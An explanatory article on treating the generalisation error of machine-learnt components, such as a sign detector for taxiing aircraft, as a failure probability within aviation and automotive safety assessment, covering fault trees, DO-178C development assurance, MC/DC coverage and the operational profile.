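# Machine-learnt components in safety-critical systems: why generalisation performance is a safety property

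## What does a learnt component do in a safety-critical system?

The safety of a system that contains a machine-learnt model depends partly on how often the model gives wrong answers on inputs it has never seen. For example, a neural network that detects road signs in camera images will miss some signs once the car is on the road, even if its developers built it exactly as they intended. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) argues that engineers should derive a model's permitted error rate from the safety target of the aircraft that uses it. This departs from normal aviation practice, in which engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware but accept software based on how rigorously it was developed.

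Learnt models already do safety-related work. In September 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Indian Railways photographs moving trains and uses an image-analysis system that raises an alert when a part is loose, hanging or missing (Akila News, December 2026, *ચાલતી ટ્રેનની સુરક્ષા ખામી પકડશે AI*). Learnt models are also used in medical imaging, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies. A mistake has worse consequences in some of these settings than in others. A driverless taxi has no driver to notice what the software missed, whereas a later inspection may still find a loose bolt that the railway's system missed.

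Quantifying such mistakes requires ideas from both safety engineering and machine learning. The National Academies found that the two communities have little contact and differ in their methods, standards and cultures.

### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how bad it is. No system has zero risk, so they call a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft may have different tolerable risks in airline and military service. Engineers list the harms a system could cause, estimate the severity and probability of each, and change the design until the risk is low enough.

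The aviation industry has written this procedure down in detail. Engineers start from failure conditions, which other industries call hazards. A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft that can harm people and that results from one or more failures, sometimes combined with weather or other circumstances. A failure can be a malfunction, such as an instrument showing the wrong altitude, or a complete loss of function, such as an instrument going blank.

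Engineers then grade each failure condition by the severity of its effects, and the grade sets the range of probability permitted for that condition. The table below gives the upper end of each range for large aeroplanes, following *System Design and Analysis* (2024) from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
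|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

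Such a limit is a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of a failure condition per flight hour, per flight or per use.

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde and the British rules that followed it. British officials in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore set a ceiling of one per ten million hours for all such causes together. Checking the total across every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The figure rests on a rough estimate and a guessed number of failure conditions, but the FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under these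 rules have had an acceptable record in service.

The regulator also limits the role of calculated probabilities. Applicants need not run a numerical analysis for minor failure conditions. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the event can happen.

A team that builds one part of an aircraft can do little with an objective for the whole aircraft, so engineers divide the objective up by drawing a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top, ask what could cause it, and work downwards until they reach events whose probability they can estimate or limit. For example, the designers of a hypothetical car that warns its driver of stop signs might decide that the warning may fail to appear at no more than 10 in every 10,000 stop signs.

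```
No warning at a stop sign                    10 in 10,000
  OR
  |-- learnt component misses the sign        8 in 10,000
  |-- warning light does not work             2 in 10,000
```

The driver gets no warning if either the light fails or the component that finds the signs misses one. The two branches therefore meet in an OR gate, and their probabilities approximately add when they are small. The total allowed is 10 in 10,000. The maker of the light can promise 2 in 10,000, which leaves 8 in 10,000 for the component that finds the signs.

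Suppose the designers fit a second light, so that the driver goes without a warning only if both lights fail. An AND gate combines the two failures by multiplying their probabilities, so 2 in 10,000 times 2 in 10,000 gives 4 in 100 million. This calculation holds only if the lights fail independently. The second light doesn't help if one blown fuse disables both. The FAA warns that this independence may not exist in practice and asks for specific studies to check it.

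The designers can estimate the light's failure rate from records of similar bulbs and circuits, but the failure rate of the part that finds the signs has to come from how often a learnt model is wrong.

### How a model is learnt and tested

A machine-learnt model is a function from inputs to outputs that developers obtain by fitting data, without writing down rules for what, say, a stop sign looks like. In supervised learning, the usual method for tasks like this one, developers collect examples and attach the correct answer, or label, to each. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain that some unknown function links every possible image to its correct label, and the learning algorithm looks for another function that comes close to it. A single frame from a high-definition camera holds more than six million numbers,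 so there are far too many possible images for any collection of examples to contain every frame the car will meet.

The algorithm needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Detectors usually need a loss that also measures, for example, how far the model misplaces an object in the image. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large network has millions or billions, to reduce the loss on the examples.

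Developers divide their examples into three sets, which *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines by purpose. The algorithm fits the model to the training data, and developers use the validation data to tune the result. They hold back the test data until the end and use it to evaluate the finished model. They keep the sets separate because a model can do very well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The National Academies point out that even if a network has zero loss on the training data, this does not guarantee zero loss on the images it processes in use.

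Generalisation means performing well on unseen inputs, and a model's generalisation error is its expected loss over the inputs it will receive in use. Developers cannot observe that error directly, so they estimate it from the test data.

For the models discussed here, training then ends. Agogino and colleagues call such a model static, meaning that its internal numbers do not change while the system is in service. If the developers later retrain on new data, they replace the model with a new one, and the old test results no longer apply to the model in the car.

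Suppose the developers of the stop-sign detector test it on 1,000 images that it has never seen, of which 200 show a stop sign.

| | Model reports a sign | Model reports no sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No sign present | 16 | 784 | 800 |

Recall is the share of the signs present that the model finds, here 190 out of 200, or 95%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. The false negative rate on test data is an estimate of the miss probability, the chance that the model misses a sign present in one image.

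The same table shows that the model raised a false alarm on 16 of the 800 images without a sign, or 2%, and was wrong on 26 of all 1,000 images, or 2.6%. The relevant figure for the failure condition at the top of the fault tree, a missing warning, is the 5% miss rate. The overall error rate is a poor substitute because it depends on how many images without a sign the testers included. A model that never reported a sign would be right on 80% of this test set and would miss every stop sign. False alarms matter for a different failure condition, such as a car braking hard for no reason, which needs its own fault tree and budget.

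### The model, the component and the conditions of use

A model that misses a stop sign in 5% of images may still meet a budget of 8 missed signs in 10,000, a rate about sixty times lower, because a car takes many images of each sign as it approaches. Software after the model can combine its answers from a run of images to decide whether a sign is there. The driver can then still get the warning if the model misses the sign in a few frames, provided that the misses do not all occur together.

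Safety engineers therefore distinguish the model from the machine-learnt component, which consists of one or more models, the hardware that runs them, the pre-processing that prepares their inputs and the post-processing that handles their outputs. Pai treats the component as a single entity, and the fault tree assigns a budget to it as a whole. The limit on the model's errors follows from that budget and from what the post-processing does with each output. Engineers have some choice in where to draw the component's boundary, but they must keep it the same throughout the calculation, or the budget will be assigned to the wrong part.

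Whether a component's mistake hurts anyone depends on the rest of the system. Paterson and colleagues give several examples from driving. A car that misses a stop sign can enter a junction at speed. A car that correctly reads a stop sign on a motorway exit, but takes it to apply to the main carriageway, may halt in fast traffic. The same mistakes could do much less harm in a system that only advises an attentive driver. Paterson and colleagues therefore hold that a safety claim about a learnt component is meaningful only for a given system, role in that system and environment.

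The operational design domain describes the environment in which a system or model is meant to work. For a driverless car, that might be dry motorways in daytime. Agogino and colleagues define a model's operational design domain as a description of the input space for which developers design the model's behaviour. They note that developers can express it through parameters, which for a sign detector might include the light, the weather, and the distance and angle of the sign.

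A test result holds only for conditions like those in the test data. If all 1,000 images in the example came from sunny afternoons, the 5% is almost no evidence of how the component performs on a wet night. According to Pai, the description of the component's domain should go beyond the usual list of conditions. It should cover how often different inputs occur, because the miss probability is an average over them, and it should include abnormal and borderline inputs as well as ordinary ones. The surrounding system must then ensure that the component receives only inputs from this domain.

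### A detector of "No Entry" signs

The clearest worked example of these ideas is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a case study, and Pai adapted it. Airports use "No Entry" signs to mark areas that aircraft must not enter. A pilot who taxis past one may end up on a road that crosses the airfield, or going the wrong way along a one-way taxiway.

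A forward-facing camera on the aircraft films the scene. Pre-processing turns the video into a sequence of images like those used to train the model. The model, a deep neural network trained on labelled images, classifies each image by whether it contains a "No Entry" sign. Post-processing confirms a sign if enough of a fixed number of consecutive results are positive, in any order. A controller then sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai studies only the warning.

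Dmitriev and colleagues counted the confirmation step as part of the braking controller. Pai moves it into the learnt component, arguing that it cannot be separated from detecting signs.

The pilot remains responsible for seeing the signs and slowing down, and the alert is a backup for a moment of distraction. Both studies therefore grade failure of the alert as minor. *Case Study*, a presentation by the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics in Munich, considers three uses for the same kind of sign-reading network. The network's role determines its development assurance level, one of five grades that set how rigorous the development process must be. It gets the second-lowest level if it only assists a pilot in full charge, and the next level up if it can stop the aircraft but the pilot can override it. In an aircraft that taxis without a pilot, it gets one of the top two levels.

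The alert fails if the equipment breaks down and no alert is available, if the system sounds an alert where there is no sign, or if it gives no alert in front of a real one. In the original fault tree, Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missed sign as equivalent to a breakdown. Pai considers this an error, because the network can fail to recognise the sign in too many images, and so give no alert, while the braking system and the cockpit warning system are both on and working.

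Pai therefore lists this event separately at the bottom of the fault tree, calls it insufficient performance, and assigns it a probability. In aviation, recommended practice is to put only hardware failures at that level.

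## Why is conventional software not given a failure probability?

Engineers give failure probabilities only to hardware, mainly because hardware wears out and software does not. The filament of a warning light eventually breaks, but nobody can predict the day. The manufacturer can run a thousand lights, count how many fail and publish a rate that should hold for the next thousand of the same make. Engineers call such a break a random failure because only a probability can describe its timing.

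Suppose instead that a programmer types the wrong speed limit into the software that switches the light on. The software gives the wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur, on every aircraft that carries it. Engineers call this a systematic failure. A second light protects the pilot against a broken filament, but a second computer running the same program makes the same mistake at the same moment. However, once the programmer corrects the number, that mistake does not come back.

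Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says in its guide *Introduction to DO-178C* that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. In a NASA tutorial on software testing, Hayhurst (2001) likewise said that statistical methods that work well for the quality of physical devices do not apply to software.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Engineers can test everything a simple device can do, and the FAA still accepts this approach for simple systems. A complex system may have too many states to test, or states that nobody can list, so the FAA accepts development assurance for these systems. Development assurance is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation. This work has to be more rigorous when a failure would have more severe effects.

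The usual guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, which appeared in December 2011. According to *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015), complying with the previous edition, DO-178B, was the primary route to regulatory approval for about two decades. DO-178C kept the same purpose. Both editions sort software into development assurance levels, which the table shows beside the probability limits for failure conditions. The table's numbers of objectives are for DO-178B and come from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

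| Severity of the failure condition | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 |

An objective might be to review the requirements or to keep records linking them to tests. At each level, people outside the development team must do some of the work.

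Engineers pass the probability limit down the fault tree to the hardware, but they assign the software a level. Pai explains that severity links the two. The worse the effect of a failure, the lower the permitted probability for the hardware and the higher the level for the software. Engineers then check the hardware against its probability limit and the software against its objectives. The guidance deliberately avoids the idea of a software failure probability.

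Two standards outside aviation similarly set numerical targets for random hardware failures and prescribe methods of work for software. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest, whereas A is the strictest in aircraft. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) shows that the standard recommends each method more or less strongly depending on the level. For example, at level C it highly recommends that software keep a reduced service going after an error, and at level D it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel.

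### How developers show that code is correct

The emergency braking system described above contains conventional software as well as a neural network. Suppose its controller must sound the alert if the system has confirmed a "No Entry" sign and the aircraft is either moving or has its brakes released. The real controller is more complicated, but this rule is enough to illustrate the evidence that developers collect.

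Developers of conventional safety-critical software begin by writing requirements at two levels. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) describes high-level requirements as what the software must do and low-level requirements as how to do it, often in formulas or near-code. "Warn a pilot who is about to pass a sign" is a high-level requirement. A rule that sets out when to warn in terms of signs, movement and brakes is low-level, provided it also defines "moving", say as faster than one knot. Reviewers check that the low-level requirements agree with the high-level ones, do not contradict each other and are precise enough to test. A programmer can then turn them into code with little room for interpretation.

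Developers next record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it, a practice called traceability. If a requirement has no code, the programmer has forgotten something. If some code has no requirement, the program may do something that nobody asked for.

Testers then use the requirements, not the code, to work out what the program should do in particular cases, including abnormal ones such as a speed sensor that sends no reading. Passing a test shows that the program meets its requirements in that case. Hayhurst warns that these tests can miss some of the code's behaviour, because the requirements may omit it or describe it too coarsely, and that tests of intended functions cannot confirm that there are no unintended ones.

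To find these gaps, developers measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the requirement-based tests have exercised. Level C software needs statement coverage, meaning every statement has run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to have come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Chilenski and Miller (1994) define it in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* as showing, by running the program, that each condition within a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome.

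The alert rule has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Sign confirmed | Aircraft moving | Brakes released | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is a sign, so they show that the sign matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for movement, and tests 3 and 4 for the brakes.

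Suppose the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", so that the alert sounds only if the aircraft is moving and its brakes are released. One test with all three conditions true and another with no sign would give full decision coverage, and the faulty program would pass both. MC/DC would also require a test that differs from the first only in that the aircraft is standing still. With a sign ahead and the brakes released, the alert should sound, but the faulty program would not sound it.

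Rushby points out that MC/DC has two further uses. Testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so full coverage shows that the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also exposes code that no test can reach, which might still run in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

All this evidence concerns whether the code matches its requirements, and it seems to work well for that purpose. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. Rushby also wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and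 Rushby, 2024) classes these crashes as system failures, in which parts that meet their own requirements interact in ways that nobody anticipated, sometimes triggered by a single fault.

### The same steps applied to a neural network

Engineers can write a high-level requirement for the network in the braking system, such as detecting a "No Entry" sign from up to 85 metres away, but not the low-level requirement, which would have to state which arrangements of pixels count as a sign. Salay and colleagues make the same point about pedestrians. A rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can remove some false detections, but no set of rules fully describes what a pedestrian looks like.

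For a machine-learnt component, developers supply examples instead of written low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore therefore treat the training data as an abstract form of those requirements and argue that developers should review it as such, checking for instance that it is sufficient, unbiased and consistent. In their example, a drone uses a network to decide from its motion sensors, altimeter and airspeed whether it has landed. A very smooth landing on wet ground might produce almost the same readings as flight, so the data would contain near-identical examples with different labels. Finding this contradiction is harder than spotting one between two written requirements, because it takes statistical analysis. Removing it may require another sensor, and even consistent data remain an incomplete specification.

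Some networks do have an exact specification. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small network to replace an algorithm that needs much more computing. Developers can in principle run the original algorithm to find the right answer for any input, whereas nobody has such an algorithm for recognising signs.

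Traceability also fails for a neural network, because the code that runs it mostly multiplies and adds, using numbers set during training. No single line or number deals with the colour of a "No Entry" sign. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that people cannot interpret these numbers, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. A reviewer therefore cannot find a forgotten or unwanted function by looking for a missing link.

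Testers can still show the network images and compare its answers with the labels, but they learn less from each result than they would with conventional code. If the alert controller works at 10 knots, it should also work at 11, because anyone can see in the code that the same branch handles both speeds. A correct answer on one image gives no comparable guarantee for a similar image. When conventional code fails a test, the programmer can find and correct the defect. But the developers of the stop-sign detector in the earlier example might still put it into service, even though it missed 10 of 200 signs. Salay and colleagues conclude that designers must assume a learnt component will fail from time to time.

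Structural coverage loses nearly all its value for a neural network. Every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A network that missed every sign would get the same score. MC/DC also loses its other uses, because full coverage no longer depends on detailed requirements and unwanted behaviour is not in a separate piece of code that the tests would leave unexecuted.

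Correcting a mistake in a network is also less predictable. A programmer can change one line, trace which requirements it affects and repeat the relevant tests. To correct a network, developers usually add examples and train it again. Salay and colleagues explain that training can settle on any of many solutions, and that even retraining on the same data may produce a different network. Developers who add pictures of signs in fog might get a network that recognises those signs but now misses some at dusk. They have to test the whole network again and can reuse little of the earlier safety assessment.

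Banks and Ashmore compare learnt software with five principles that they find behind existing safety standards. They judge that current practice can adequately satisfy two of them, identifying safety requirements for the whole system and seeking confidence in proportion to the risk. Developers have difficulty with the other three: preserving the intent of the requirements as they break them down, showing that the software satisfies them, and finding hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw review aviation standards for systems, software and hardware and similarly find that they do not directly apply to machine learning, because data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain and engineers can verify little by looking inside them.

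### An early count for road vehicles

In 2017 Salay and colleagues measured the mismatch for cars using the first edition of ISO 26262, whose part on software lists 75 development techniques. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and would connect the units with ordinary code. They then checked whether each of the 34 techniques would work for a learnt unit.

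Some techniques needed no change to work for neural networks. Testing at the boundaries of the input range does not depend on how the unit was built, and developers can inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing its numbers at random. Other techniques needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read a program step by step. About 40% did not apply at all, including a rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose, which has no meaning for a network. The techniques that the standard highly recommends were more often applicable, but mostly at the lower safety levels.

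The count behind the 40% gives a rule about variable names the same weight as a major test method, so the figure does not measure how much safety is lost. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of learnt units could achieve it by other means. The naming rule, for instance, is meant to make mistakes easier to see.

They also recommended dropping the demand for a complete specification where nobody can write one. Developers would instead have to specify their training data and protect the system against the network's errors, for example by running two differently trained pedestrian detectors and watching for disagreement. They doubted that better data alone could make errors rare enough at the higher safety levels. They advised against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands,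 because these have no separate units to assess.

ISO replaced the document they analysed with a second edition in 2018. It then published ISO 21448 in 2022, on hazards that arise without any malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

### What still applies to learnt components

Much of the software in a learnt component is conventional, and developers can apply the full development process for conventional software to it. In the braking system, this includes the code that prepares the video and the code that counts positive results before confirming a sign. Banks and Ashmore also count the learning algorithm itself as conventional, since developers can write requirements for it at both levels.

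The same methods apply to converting the trained model into the deployed one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers train models on powerful computers, with tools that may be unsuitable for aircraft, and run them on much smaller computers on board. The conversion can introduce small differences, for example if it rounds the learnt numbers. The right output for any image is whatever the trained model computes, so developers have an exact specification for this step. They can run both versions on the same images and investigate every discrepancy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to document each transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If applicants later change the on-board computer, they must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

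Such checks can establish that the model on the aircraft is the one the developers trained. If that model misses 5% of signs, a faithful copy will miss the same signs.

### The case for giving software a failure probability

Software reliability researchers have long argued that conventional programs have failure probabilities too, because the inputs that trigger a fault arrive at random even though the fault is always there. Suppose the wrong speed limit in the warning software causes a failure only when an aircraft approaches a sign at 20 to 25 knots. If this happens on one flight in 10,000, and nobody can predict which, the warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given flight.

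According to Rushby, nuclear regulators already assume that the software of a protection system contains faults, and require extensive random testing to show that it fails less than about once in 1,000 demands. Even this modest figure is hard to establish because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, testers must draw the tests at random from an accurate operational profile, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. Direct testing cannot demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure that aviation requires for catastrophic failure conditions. DO-178C has a section on software reliability models, but the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists it under alternative methods, outside the usual route to approval.

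With each step up in severity, the permitted failure probability falls by a factor of a hundred, and software developers usually respond by collecting more evidence that their code is correct. This approach has its own weakness, since Rushby finds that little attention has gone to why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer.

Rushby's answer uses an idea from the reliability researchers Antonia Bertolino, Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood. They call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it is in use. This is a stronger property than correctness, because correct software can still follow a bad requirement. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but careful development can make it more probable. In simplified form, the chance that the software fails on a given occasion is then limited as follows:

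```
chance of failure  ≤  chance that the software is imperfect
                      × chance that it fails if it is imperfect
```

Nuclear regulators assume that software is certain to be imperfect and rely on testing to show that the probability of imperfect software failing is below 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that good development practice reduces the probability of imperfection to 1 in 10, testers would need to show only that imperfect software has a failure probability below 1 in 100. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on development assurance to make imperfection very improbable.

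Rushby doubts that this assurance alone achieves one in a billion. Software has contributed to several incidents on aircraft types with far less than a billion hours of service, which suggests a failure rate of perhaps 1 in 10 million per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, although they take no formal credit for it, and this testing may keep the second factor below 1 in 1,000. On these rough figures, software assured to even the strictest level would still have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect.

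A learnt model differs in the first factor of this calculation, the chance that it is imperfect. The stop-sign detector missed 10 signs in its own test, so that chance is 1, and no evidence of careful development can lower it. Careful development can still reduce the number of errors and make the test results more trustworthy, but the safety claim has to rest on how often the model fails, as it does for software in a nuclear protection system.

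## How can a deterministic model have a failure probability?

A model that no longer changes is deterministic, so it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. If the network in the braking system misses a "No Entry" sign in an image, it will miss the sign every time it receives that image, on every aircraft. Its errors are therefore systematic, like those of conventional code. It still has a failure probability because nobody can predict which images the camera will take on the next taxi run.

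Reliability researchers make the same argument for conventional software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) adds that the usual terms are misleading, because "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, not the series of failures a user sees. Littlewood therefore considers the same probabilistic measures appropriate for both software and hardware.

Developers are also uncertain about which inputs the model gets wrong, so they do not know the exact failure probability. An engineer with a complete list of the images that the network misses, and how often each one occurs, could calculate that probability exactly but still could not say whether the next image would be on the list. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) separates these two uncertainties. Evidence from development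 and testing can make engineers more confident about the value of the failure probability, but they still cannot predict the next input.

### Adding up the inputs that the model gets wrong

Pai defines a model's failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs:

```
failure probability = Σ wrong(x) × Pr(x)      (sum over every possible input x)

wrong(x) = 1 if the model's answer to x is incorrect, 0 if it is correct
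Pr(x)    = how often x occurs, as a share of all inputs in use
```

For a fixed model, wrong(x) never changes for a given input x. The randomness comes only from which input occurs, and the operational profile, Pr(x), gives the probability of each one. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong.

Suppose a sign detector is wrong on every image in which the sun is directly behind the sign, and right on all others. The table shows how often it would receive each kind of image at two imaginary airports.

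| Kind of image | Model's answer | Share at airport A | Share at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in ordinary daylight | Right | 70% | 60% |
| Sign at night | Right | 28.8% | 34% |
| Sign with the sun behind it | Wrong | 1.2% | 6% |
| **Failure probability** | | **1.2%** | **6%** |

The detector fails five times as often at airport B, perhaps because more of the taxiways there face the evening sun. The network is identical at both airports. Its failure probability would be zero at an airport where the sun never shone from behind a sign.

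A failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its environment. Littlewood makes the same point about conventional software, noting that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, draw a comparison with hardware, whose failure probability varies with temperature. They suggest that a driving system might need one distribution of inputs for a Californian highway and another for an old Italian city.

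The choice of inputs also explains why the stop-sign detector in the earlier example had two error rates. Its overall error rate of 2.6% is calculated over the profile of all images, and its miss rate of 5% is calculated over the profile of images that contain a sign.

### Why this equals the generalisation error

Machine learning researchers reach the same quantity from another direction. Their generalisation error, the expected loss in use, has this formula:

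```
R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

f(x) = the model's answer to input x
y    = the correct answer
E    = the average over all pairs (x, y), weighted by how often each pair occurs
```

Pai proves that with zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the generalisation error is exactly the failure probability. Written out with one extra step, the proof runs as follows:

```
R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]                        (1)
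     = Σx Σy  loss(f(x), y) × Pr(x, y)           (2)
     = Σx Σy  wrong(x) × Pr(x, y)                (3)
     = Σx  wrong(x) × Σy Pr(x, y)                (4)
     = Σx  wrong(x) × Pr(x)                      (5)
     = failure probability
```

Line 1 is the definition, and line 2 writes the average as a sum over every combination of an input and an answer. Line 3 replaces the loss with wrong(x), since both are 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. In line 4, wrong(x) moves outside the inner sum because it is the same for every y. The inner sum then adds the frequency of the image with a sign to its frequency without one, which gives the image's total frequency. The result is line 5, the formula for the failure probability.

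The proof is short because the two fields had defined nearly the same quantity in different words. Pai states the result for models that choose between two answers, but the proof works for any number. Zhao and colleagues had already noted in 2020, for any number of classes, that generalisation error under zero-one loss is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the safety standard IEC 61508.

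Line 3 assumes that each input has exactly one correct answer. Otherwise wrong(x) has no fixed value. Suppose that on a hazy day a distant "No Entry" sign and a distant red panel produce exactly the same pixels, and that 70% of such images come from signs. A model that reports a sign is wrong on 30% of them, and a model that reports no sign is wrong on 70%. No model can have an error rate below 30% on these images, because they contain nothing that distinguishes the sign from the panel.

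Statisticians call the error rate of the best possible model the Bayes error. The errors on the hazy image are not systematic, because the same answer to the same pixels is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. More training would not reduce these errors, though a sharper camera might. The generalisation error is still the long-run share of wrong answers, but engineers can no longer trace it to a fixed set of failing inputs. Pai's case study avoids this difficulty by assuming that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign.

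The result also depends on the loss. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) evaluates a model that outputs a number, and one of the error measures it uses is the average distance between the estimated and true weights. This average is not a failure probability, because with an average error of 50 kg, the estimate could be wrong by 200 kg or more on a quarter of flights, or never. To get a failure probability, engineers would have to decide how large an error the helicopter can tolerate, then count every larger error as 1 and every other error as 0.

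### The same formula for conventional code

The formula does not require the function f to be learnt. *Guidelines for statistical testing*, a handbook on measuring software reliability, describes conventional programs in the same way. Some of a program's possible inputs are failure points, on which it gives an unacceptable output, and the operational profile determines how often the program receives them. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) uses the same notation, by design, for drawing a program's test inputs at random and a learning algorithm's examples.

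In the earlier example of the wrong speed limit, every approach to a sign at 20 to 25 knots is a failure point. Correcting the number removes all these points at once and reduces the failure probability by 1 in 10,000. The handbook calls this reduction the size of the fault.

Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood cites an analysis of problem reports for large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A team could remove many of these faults without making the program noticeably more reliable.

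Developers of conventional safety-critical software nevertheless try to remove every failure point they find. If they succeed completely, the sum is zero under any operational profile, and they don't need to know how often each input occurs. Developers of a sign detector cannot eliminate every failure, so they try to limit the total frequency of the images on which it fails. The number of such images does not matter in itself. A detector could fail on billions of pixel arrangements that no aircraft camera would ever record, and these would add nothing to its failure probability.

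The operational profile therefore matters much more for a learnt model. A mistaken estimate of how often a program receives certain inputs does no harm if the program handles all of them correctly. For the detector in the table, the same mistake could make an actual failure probability of 6% look like 1.2%.

Zhao and colleagues would still aim for an empty set. They argue that developers of safety-critical networks should try to reduce every avoidable part of the generalisation error to zero, leaving only the Bayes error. They compare this with the idea, described above, that careful development makes conventional software more likely to be perfect. Developers can reasonably aim for zero avoidable error in training, but they can't base a safety claim on that aim.

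Developers can find every failing input if there are few enough inputs to check them all and they know the right answer for each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a network that replaces a set of lookup tables. The developers divide the input space into a finite grid, compare the network with the tables at every point and store every deviation, so they do not have to estimate performance on unseen inputs. The method would not work for camera images, which are too numerous and have no table of right answers.

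### The objection that software has no constant failure probability

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject this approach for conventional software. Many reliability models treat each run of a program as a trial with the same probability of success, as if the program were tossing a biased coin. Daniels and Tudor object that most programs store information between runs. In their example, a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times in a row and then produces a wrong output. Testers who had watched those successful runs would be very confident in the program just before its first failure.

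They add that testers can overlook changes in a program's surroundings. A program that mishandles 29 February could start work on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure and fail the next day. They also point to the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change from Ariane 4's conditions had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

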